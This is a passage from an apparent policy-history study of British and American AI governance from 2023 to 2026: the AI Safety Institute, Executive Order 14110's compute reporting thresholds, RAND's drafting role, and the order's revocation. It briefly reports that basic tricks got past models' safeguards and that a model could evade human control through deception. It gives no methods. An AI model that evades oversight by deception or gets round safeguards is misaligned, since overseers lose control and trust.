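The dates for the two joint tests come from the AI Security Institute, which took that name in February 2025. By the end of 2024, the public could name two models that the British government had tested before release, though the true number may be higher. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung reported evaluations of 16 models by November 2024, but that total includes models already on sale, and they didn't say how many had been tested before release. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that had worked with the institute, but said the list was incomplete. It didn't include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Inflection or xAI, which had also taken part in the Bletchley session.

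The institute's testing became quite sophisticated. It put hundreds of automated questions to each model, had specialists try to get dangerous help from it, and ran studies in which novices attempted a harmful task with and without AI. In April 2024, an exercise on publicly available models found that basic tricks could get past their safeguards. But much of the material was too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether a British test ever delayed a release or led a company to fix something beforehand. Such a delay or fix would be the best evidence that the advice improved decisions as well as informing them.

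Other results are easier to see. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, software for running evaluations, and by November other governments and some leading developers were using it. The Bletchley summit had also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Bengio, with a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The interim version came out in May 2024. At a second summit that month, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. By November ten governments or groups of governments had a similar institute. MLex's *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* was less positive about this, reporting that the first real signs of collaboration came only after a year, in the joint test of Anthropic's model.

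The institute also survived a change of government when Labour won the July 2024 election. Labour said it would give the institute a basis in law, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed, but Parliament had passed no such law by the end of the year. Companies could still refuse to hand over a new model for testing, or release one that had done badly in the tests.

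## Did prepared experts shape Executive Order 14110?

The American government claimed the power to demand information from AI companies, while Britain relied on what they volunteered. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed two days before the Bletchley summit, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests.

The American case is also better documented. RAND, which Matheny had run since July 2022, says its researchers contributed to the order. Matheny and a colleague had publicly proposed several of the order's measures to the Senate earlier in 2023.

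### What developers had to report

The reporting duties in section 4.2 applied to any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), defines this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is, or could easily become, very good at tasks that threaten security. It gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Schiff had found almost no concern about the last of these in the federal documents of 2016 to 2020.

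These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them from attack
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the duties covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where these were and how powerful they were. The order set that threshold at $10^{20}$ operations per second, with fast networking between the machines. The two figures fit together, since a cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would need

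$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

to reach the threshold for models. At a third of that speed it would take about five weeks.

Section 4.2 did not let the government stop a training run or block a release, and it isn't clear that companies had to test anything. Until official testing guidance existed, the order required a company to report only the results of tests it "has conducted", so a company that ran none would have had none to report. *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy* (Raul and Mushka, 2024) nevertheless calls the red-team testing mandatory.

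Section 4.2 cites the Defense Production Act as its legal basis. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct parts of the economy for national security. Both Trump and Biden had used it to get medical equipment made during the pandemic. Raul and Mushka thought courts would give a president considerable deference on national security, though they didn't know how a challenge would go.

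Within weeks, Republicans objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act. According to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked why Biden would use emergency powers on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. Chilson (2024) told a House committee that the order would have been on solid ground if it had kept to the government's own use of AI, and that section 4.2 misused the act. Because the order relied on a disputed reading of an old law, it could be challenged in court as well as undone after an election.

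### Most of the order was about something else

Only the first of the order's eight principles is about safety and security. The others concern innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counted 150 requirements. Some applied to patents, housing, schools and hospitals.

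Even section 4, on safety and security, covers much more than frontier models. It gave the Treasury 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cyberattacks. It also required the defence and homeland security departments to try out AI for finding flaws in government software. Other parts deal with labels for AI-generated images and text, and with the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Experts could have written all of section 4.2 and still have had little to do with most of the order. However, Raul and Mushka point out that the order mostly told agencies to use powers they already had, and they describe its reporting duties for developers as unprecedented.

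### Where the threshold came from

Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 that governments track the computing power developers use, but they didn't propose a legal threshold. The version in the order took shape in public over about seven months.

On 8 March 2023 Matheny told a Senate committee that the government should consider tracking where high-performance AI hardware goes and what people use it for. His testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), gives no threshold and doesn't mention the Defense Production Act.

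Six weeks later he was much more specific. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his testimony of 19 April to another committee, he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His example thresholds were 1,000 AI chips for clusters, $10^{27}$ "bit operations" for training runs and 100 billion parameters for models. He didn't define a bit operation, but if a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 of them, his threshold for training runs comes to about $6 \times 10^{25}$ ordinary operations, a little below the order's threshold.

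The order's figure of $10^{26}$ operations was in print by July 2023. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave it as an example of a simple threshold above which any foundation model might have dangerous capabilities. They suggested that the threshold might have to fall as algorithms improved, and warned that someone could take a freely available model just below it and train it further. Anderljung had also published with Dafoe, so the paper came from the network the strategy had built.

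Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked at the White House, used the same number before another Senate subcommittee on 19 September. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) proposed security requirements for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". Murdick, CSET's executive director, testified at the same hearing, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Senators seeking advice on AI and national security therefore called on prepared experts, among others.

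The Biden administration chose to set the order's compute threshold above every existing model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes thresholds that cover only future models from ones that cover the best current models or go lower still. The European Union's AI Act uses $10^{25}$ operations, which covers models already at the frontier. The higher American threshold placed almost no burden on companies on the day Biden signed the order. It also had a better chance of giving officials some warning, because the first model to cross it would be new.

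*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed a different design, in which cloud companies would check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train an advanced model, starting at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2. The order told the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud companies, but only for foreign customers and with the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. These rules built on a separate order about foreign hackers that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office.

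### RAND's part in the drafting

RAND's role became public through a Politico article in December 2023. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny a hostile letter demanding an account of RAND's work on the order. Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND was helping with the drafting days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. But according to Cruz's letter, Politico reported that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist (a title held by Alstott), had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4.

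Neither Cruz nor RAND was a neutral witness. In the same letter, Cruz presented AI regulation as an opportunity for the administration to spy on Americans and restrict their speech. By September 2025, RAND had good reason to play the work down. That month, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News for the article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it.

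These accounts are less contradictory than they sound. Matheny could have stayed out of the drafting while his staff helped with it, although it is odd to say he had no role when he had publicly recommended the order's legal basis six months earlier. RAND and its critics agree that RAND helped officials before the order came out, but they disagree about how much, and the drafts that would settle this aren't public.

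Cruz's letter also claims that the order captures all six of Alstott's recommendations. The texts don't bear this out:

| Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with over 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters above a higher threshold, and cloud companies would report foreign customers |
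| Developers must protect models above $10^{26}$ operations from theft | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations report what protection they have |
| Independent assessors check models before and during training and before release, and can hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their own red-team tests |
| Companies and government get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No such safe harbour in the sections on reporting, infrastructure or weapons |
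| Sellers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines must check their customers | A framework encourages sellers of DNA to screen customers |
| Sellers must screen DNA sequences above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The framework covers screening, and federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it |

The order covers nearly the same subjects as Alstott's proposals but requires much less. Alstott wanted something like the aviation regulator's review of rocket launches, whereas the order left the assessment to the companies. The order's cluster threshold is also weaker. It corresponds to about 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's number, based on Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, which has a theoretical maximum of about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision.

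Alstott's testimony may also resemble the order because both came from the same discussions, not because the order drew on the testimony. If RAND was already helping the White House in September, he may have been telling the Senate what he and officials had worked out together. Matheny's April testimony is better evidence because it came so early.

### Other routes to the President

Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. He was a veteran Democratic policy adviser with no background in AI governance research. In *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based partly on two interviews with him, Reed describes meeting that spring with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology. They argued that society had lost its first contest with AI, over social media, and that tools like ChatGPT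 would soon be able to imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed says the meeting strengthened his belief that generative AI could shake the foundations of American life.

Reed had helped set up Harris's organisation in 2018. That relationship and Harris's years of work on a related problem got him a hearing at the right moment. This is much how the preparation strategy is supposed to work, but it happened through a different network with different concerns. Reed said that voice cloning kept him awake at night and that the White House was as worried about scammers as about homemade bioweapons.

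Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, introduced him to ChatGPT in March 2023 by demonstrating it on a laptop in the Oval Office, according to Levy (2024) in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. Levy attributes the whole effort to the shock that the chatbot caused. This fits Kingdon's idea of a symbol that reinforces existing worries.

Reed was already worried about the power of large technology companies. AI was the last item on a list of technology problems he wrote for a colleague early in the administration. A federal privacy bill failed in 2022. According to the profile of Reed, that failure cemented the view that Congress was too slow for such subjects and moved technology policy towards the White House. By autumn 2023 he was chairing meetings on AI up to three times a week with the national security adviser, the head of the National Economic Council and Prabhakar.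 An expert who wanted to influence the order therefore had to persuade only a few people, nearly all on the president's staff.

The companies also had access to the White House. In May, officials there met the heads of OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and told them to return within a month with ideas for rules. This led to the voluntary commitments of July. Raul and Mushka list internal and external testing, information sharing and watermarking among the promises, and say that the order built on these commitments. The companies had therefore already agreed in principle to test their models and share some information, which makes it harder to give RAND sole credit for section 4.2.

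Civil rights groups got much of what they wanted from a different part of the order, and may have shaped it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy & Technology, said in late summer that she and her allies were working to keep the White House focused on biased algorithms. After the order was issued, she was "thrilled" with measures such as an inquiry into whether AI screening of tenants breaks housing law. The section on civil rights also cites the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Reed had overseen before ChatGPT was released. If prepared experts steered the White House towards catastrophic risk, they did so without crowding out civil rights.

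### How far the evidence goes

The experts were in place early enough. Buchanan was already working at the White House, and Matheny had described the reporting duties to the Senate in April. Buchanan's exact contribution is harder to establish. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny, while still in government, assigned him to help craft AI policy, but they don't show who wrote which part of the order. Buchanan told the paper that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

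The order's text is the strongest evidence that prepared experts shaped it. The companies' commitments could explain a general duty to share information. But the order applies the same statute as Matheny's proposal to the same three things (clusters, training runs and trained models), which is much harder to explain unless somebody in the White House knew the proposal. The number $10^{26}$ is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who wanted a round figure just above the largest known models would probably have chosen it. Some parts of the order also have no public precedent at RAND. In their testimony, neither Matheny nor Alstott mentioned a separate threshold for biological models or the networking speed that helps define a cluster.

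The decision-makers' public statements point mostly to Harris, Prabhakar and the shock of ChatGPT. These statements are good evidence of why they wanted an order but poor evidence of who supplied its technical clauses, because a deputy chief of staff is unlikely to discuss details like networking speeds with a journalist.

Biden would almost certainly have signed some kind of AI order without any of the prepared experts. Reed and Prabhakar both wanted one, and by the autumn Biden did too. But Section 4.2 would probably have looked different. Officials might have written the July commitments into the order for the companies that had signed them, or covered models above a certain number of parameters, or left frontier models to Congress. Someone at the Commerce Department, which already used chip performance in its export controls, might still have thought of a compute reporting threshold.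 But the department would have needed to settle on the threshold, the statute and the list of tests within a few months, and RAND already had all three ready.

This supports Dafoe's version of the strategy better than Friedman's. Matheny worked out the threshold and legal basis for his proposal between two Senate hearings, after ChatGPT had appeared and the policy window had opened. He could do this because he knew the technology, the government and the statute. A draft written in 2019 would have needed a different threshold and possibly a different law.

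### Carrying it out

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting reports. Just before that deadline, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to survey AI companies, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 29 January 2024, the White House announced that agencies had met every 90-day deadline and that developers of the most powerful systems were already submitting reports, including safety test results.

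It is a little puzzling what companies reported under the order. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found no publicly known model above the main threshold of $10^{26}$ operations that February, and only one that appeared to exceed the biological threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still found none above $10^{26}$ a year later, by which time Trump had revoked the order. Companies probably reported planned training runs and very large computing clusters, which the order also covered. Officials may therefore have learned what was coming, but as far as the public record shows, no finished general-purpose model crossed the main threshold while the order was in force.

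*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that governments can run this kind of reporting. It adds that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if a company wanted to hide something. The government had no technical way to check a developer's reported training compute or detect a training run the developer had left out.

Scholars at Stanford tracked agencies' progress on all 150 requirements. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* found that, at 90 days, agencies had disclosed their progress much better than under earlier AI orders, partly because this one clearly assigned tasks and deadlines. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* later reported better compliance but "persistent challenges", and said the work needed sustained attention from senior officials. According to Stanford HAI, the scholars' public tracker was last updated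 for progress on 18 June 2024. The White House issued further fact sheets in July and October, but these were the administration's reports on its own work, so there is no independent final count.

The order gave the main testing work to NIST, the standards agency, which had 270 days to write guidance on red-team tests and to start developing ways to measure dangerous capabilities. At the time of the Bletchley summit, the administration announced US AISI, which would sit inside NIST. In February 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, became the institute's director. The Commerce Department launched a consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other organisations to support the institute, as Nover reported in *Biden preaches AI safety*.

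That April, Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety. He had co-written the 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks and sat on the British taskforce's advisory board, so he is the clearest case of an expert carrying the same ideas into both governments. His appointment attracted hostile coverage, and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* treated it as evidence of a wider campaign. Kelly came from the president's staff, as Ilott had from the prime minister's. Both governments seem to have wanted an insider to run the institution, with a specialist in charge of the science.

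In August 2024 US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with Britain before the end of the year. Both agreements were voluntary. The order required the developers it covered to report their own red-team tests, but government scientists still needed a company's consent to test its model.

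## How much of the 2023 policy survived 2025?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. By early June, the United States and Britain had both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Testing fared much better than the order. The British institute that does it survived a change of governing party, another change of prime minister and the abolition of its own department between July 2024 and late 2026.

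### From the revocation to the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Order 14110, as one item on a long list in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). His order opens with complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and climate regulation, and its statement of purpose does not mention AI. He rescinded 78 Biden orders and memoranda that day, by his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Order 14110 appears in clause (ggg), according to notes to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, which makes it the 59th item if the lettering has no gaps.

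The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal the 2023 order, and three days after revoking it Trump signed a replacement, Order 14179. Published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the new order makes "America's global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy, calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and imposes no duties on developers.

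Trump did not cancel everything agencies had done under Biden's order. He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review all of it and identify whatever conflicted with the new aim. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those items where the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. A testing method that didn't conflict with the aim, for example, could stay. Trump also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda "as necessary", one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it, as Akin's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains.

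The 2023 policy's instruction to write rules about cloud companies' foreign customers built on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021. That order was not among the 78 documents he later rescinded, all of which were Biden's.

In February the two governments changed their diplomatic position as well. Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (quoted in Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. Britain said the declaration lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. The refusal did not cancel anything agreed at Bletchley, but it was a striking change for Britain, which had hosted the first of these summits fifteen months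 earlier.

Days later, on 14 February, the technology secretary Peter Kyle turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. On 3 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Order 14179 gave the administration 180 days, until 22 July, to produce an action plan, and it published its AI Action Plan that month. On 23 July Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and to export American AI technology, both listed on a White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The permit order also revoked Biden's other notable AI order, the one on infrastructure from 14 January 2025.

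### What the new names changed

It helps to look separately at what each institute was for, who worked there and what it did, because a government can rename an institute without changing its work, or dismiss its scientists and keep the name.

The institute's remit changed at the edges. It gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and it would no longer study bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth had some grounds for this, since the director of GCHQ had sat on his advisory board in 2023.

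The institute's 2023 plans included bias, but the paper by Shevlane and colleagues that shaped the institute's tests for dangerous capabilities mostly left it out. Kyle therefore cut a subject that the prepared experts had done little to introduce and kept the ones they had brought in. Anyone who thinks a narrow network steered policy towards its own concerns could fairly point out that those concerns lasted longer than the others.

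Computing was wrong to conclude that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" too and concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. A written statement to Parliament ten days after the renaming, in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), cited the scientific report chaired by Bengio and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. It also promised that the institute would test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better described the institute's focus on serious risks.

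The AI Now Institute raised a better objection in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It saw the defence partnership as a turn towards military and security services using frontier models, and argued that such use carries its own security risks because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack. An institute that works closely with the defence ministry may find it awkward to point out those risks. That is a risk to the institute's independence, but it isn't evidence that the institute tested less.

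The American remit changed more. Lutnick complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He said CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government. It would also compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Some of these tasks are advocacy, whereas US AISI started out as a testing body.

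But Lutnick kept the testing. CAISI would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate models for risks to national security. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not mention models that evade human control through deception, a risk that was included in Biden's order and that the British government told Parliament it was worried about. "Such as" leaves room for that risk, and a CAISI scientist could probably have studied deception under another heading.

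Observers disagreed about how much the American change mattered. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, said the institute's "core mission" had survived because both parties, industry and the public supported it. Carvao's *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (2025) described a pivot from reducing long-term risk and holding developers to account towards speed and competition. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported both a stronger focus on commercial potential and continued work on safety. MacKenzie was right that CAISI would still test models, but Carvao was right that its priorities had changed, since it was now also supposed to serve American AI companies. This second role would matter most if a test found a danger in an American company's model, because CAISI would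 have to report the danger and also promote the product.

Staff are harder to compare, because Lutnick's statement did not mention them. One British example is Jade Leung, who joined the Taskforce in October 2023. In September 2026 she became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is the person who best fits the preparation strategy, and she kept her influence under three prime ministers from two parties.

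### What was left by late 2026

The table sets out the main measures that began in 2023 and what became of them.

| Measure | Legal form | What happened in 2025 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on training runs, clusters and test results | Executive order, using the Defense Production Act | Trump revoked the order | Still revoked |
| The order's instructions to agencies on bias, workers, privacy and much else | Executive order | Trump revoked the order and had agencies review what they had done under it | Still revoked, though individual pieces of work may remain |
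| US AISI | Office inside NIST, without a statute | Lutnick renamed it and gave it duties to industry | Has a third name and about $10 million a year |
| UK AISI | Part of a ministry, without a statute | Kyle renamed it and narrowed its remit | In the Cabinet Office, with about £66 million a year and more promised |
| Testing before release, as agreed at Bletchley | Political statement | Both renamed institutes kept voluntary testing | UK AISI tests leading models before release |
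| American companies' safety commitments | Voluntary promises | Trump had nothing to revoke | The companies have signed a new voluntary accord |

The budget figures come from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, and WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story that puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The American body's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump now calls the technology "super intelligence". NIST changed its web page *Super intelligence* (2017) in September 2026 to match the new term, but the page still lists testing and evaluation among the agency's tasks.

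Only the voluntary measures lasted. The reports required of frontier developers under section 4.2, the one large compulsory measure, have ended. Handing over a model is still voluntary in both countries, as it was before 2025. This is a mixed result for anyone who hoped that early policies would persist. A company can leave a voluntary scheme whenever a test becomes inconvenient, so such a scheme may survive partly because its members have to do so little.

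Compute thresholds have outlasted the American executive order that made them famous. The European Union's AI Act has one, and California has passed its own law on frontier models, SB 53. No American president can revoke either law by executive order. Counting only federal measures would therefore miss some of what remains from 2023.

### Why the British institute lasted

Money is the most concrete reason. According to Mint, the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. At £66 million a year this would last more than three and a half years, so it is presumably a multi-year settlement. 2025 was also the year of the Paris refusal and the renaming, when the government was talking mostly about growth, so ministers could easily have let the institute fade away if they had wanted to.

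In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years' budget at the old rate. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, links the pledge to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. That makes the new money weaker evidence that the 2023 policy lasted, because a government alarmed by these incidents might have funded an institute in 2026 even if it had closed the old one, though it would have had to hire the scientists again.

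The institute also suited both Sunak, who wanted to lead the world on AI safety, and Labour, which wanted growth and security. Kyle announced the new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and said that public confidence would encourage people to adopt the technology. In the same press release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company would keep working closely with the institute on evaluating AI. He might have been less willing to promise this to a regulator that could block his products. DSIT's 2023 decision to make the institute "not a regulator" left it weak, but also gave the companies little reason to lobby for its closure.

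The change of government in 2024 was a fairly gentle test for the institute, because Labour had no quarrel with it and had promised to give it a basis in law. No British prime minister has campaigned against the institute the way Trump's party campaigned against Biden's order. So an institute without a statute can survive a change of party, but whether one could survive a hostile government has not been tested in Britain.

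A second test came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. He scrapped DSIT on his first day, as Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* reported, and both its secretary of state and science minister left the government. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around again would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. The AI institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, kept his job. The institute's survival suggests that it did not depend on one department or one patron.

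The institute's work has since spread from testing to advising the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter to Burnham from its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which the directors believed while remaining "highly uncertain". Burnham repeated this conclusion to a committee of MPs that day. The directors also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute now does something close to what Whittlestone and Clark wanted in 2021, which was for officials to study the technology continually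 and be able to tell a prime minister what is coming.

The institute still lacks the power that Ilott and Leung asked for. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also tasked it with publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. A month earlier, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) had described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew. The arrangement that made the institute easy to keep may not satisfy people who now want to place obligations on companies.

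### Three explanations of the American reversal

The most popular explanation is that Biden relied on executive action, which his successor could undo alone. This explains how quickly the policy was reversed, since Trump revoked the order with a single clause.

Legal form determined how easily Trump could undo a policy, however, not whether he wanted to. US AISI had no statute either, and his officials kept it. Biden's two AI orders had the same legal form, but Trump revoked the one on safety on his first day and left the one on infrastructure for six months, until he had his own order on data centres to replace it. The infrastructure order was only six days old when he took office, so it may have been too new for the first-day list of revocations. But Trump also wanted data centres, so he had less reason to hurry.

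The change of party better explains why Trump wanted to rescind Biden's AI order. He rescinded many of Biden's orders at once, and Republicans in Congress had attacked the AI order within weeks of its signing. If Biden's party had kept the White House, the order would very probably have survived January 2025. But Britain changed party six months earlier and kept its AI Safety Institute, so a change of party is not enough by itself. AI policy had also become more partisan in Washington than in London.

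The remaining explanation is that the public lost interest. Berger reported less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023, which must have made Biden's order easier to revoke, since few voters would notice. But presidents don't usually revoke an order just because people have forgotten it. The events of 2026 are a better test, because public concern about AI grew enormously that year. Trump responded in September by calling for a "STRONG AND SMART" president as the only guardrail. He later signed an accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, but the accord is voluntary. He did not bring back Biden's order. If fading attention had been the main cause of the reversal, renewed attention should have done more to undo it.

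So the most likely explanation is that a hostile party came to power, the policy was in a form it could cancel at once, and it had little to lose by doing so. The hostility most needs explaining, because the parties had not always been divided over AI.

### How AI became a party issue

Jacobson and colleagues, including the Schiff who coded the federal documents, studied state legislatures from 2019 to 2022. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators and got replies from 129, in 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the respondents, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the response rate was below 2% and the respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

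About two-thirds of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Most (73%) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, including 70% of Republicans. But the parties disagreed over methods. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

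That last gap is a problem for the preparation strategy, which was largely a plan to give governments more expertise. Somewhat more encouragingly, legislators of both parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on specific questions of ethics or security.

Jacobson and colleagues then followed four regulations through three states to see what set the parties against each other:

- **Idaho, 2019:** A bill on software that assesses defendants before trial at first required proof that the software was free of bias. After opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and kept public access to the data. The legislature passed it unanimously.
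- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021:** A law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later an amendment made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity. It had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.
- **Colorado, 2021:** A bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set insurers and chambers of commerce against civil rights and consumer groups. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.
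- **Colorado, 2022:** Six academics supported limits on facial recognition in policing and schools, and only two witnesses opposed them. Some of the previous year's loudest Republican opponents voted in favour.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make a new subject partisan: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for it, and which older policy area it becomes part of. Legislators who treat AI as a new technical problem have no party line to follow until it becomes a matter of racial justice or business regulation. Jacobson and colleagues call the deliberate choice of a friendly policy area "subsystem shopping". They also warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a mild rule to prevent a stronger one and Democrats accept it as a first step towards one.

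Biden's order did almost everything they would advise against. It put the reporting of training runs (section 4.2) into the same document as civil rights, housing and labour, and it added new duties for business. Trump's complaint about "engineered social agendas" and Lutnick's about censorship fit the social parts of the order much better than the reporting rules. A separate order on frontier models and national security might have survived. CAISI provides some support for this, because its testing for weapons and cyberattacks outlasted the change of president. So does UK AISI, where Kyle dropped the work on bias and kept the rest, much as Idaho's legislators had.

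But McMorris Rodgers and Chilson had objected to section 4.2 itself and to using an emergency law to regulate AI developers. A narrower order would have raised the same objections. The study also covers only state bills that passed, and it ends before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show that the same things divided Congress. Its best evidence about experts comes from the facial recognition case, which is also the least like 2023. In that case the developers were badly organised and police witnesses disagreed with each other, whereas by 2023 the president was listening to the frontier companies.

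### Could Congress have passed a law?

In the autumn of 2023 an AI statute seemed possible, since bills were already before Congress and Schumer was planning his push for January. If early agreement on AI was real but temporary, as Jacobson and colleagues think, those months were probably Congress's best chance to pass one for some time.

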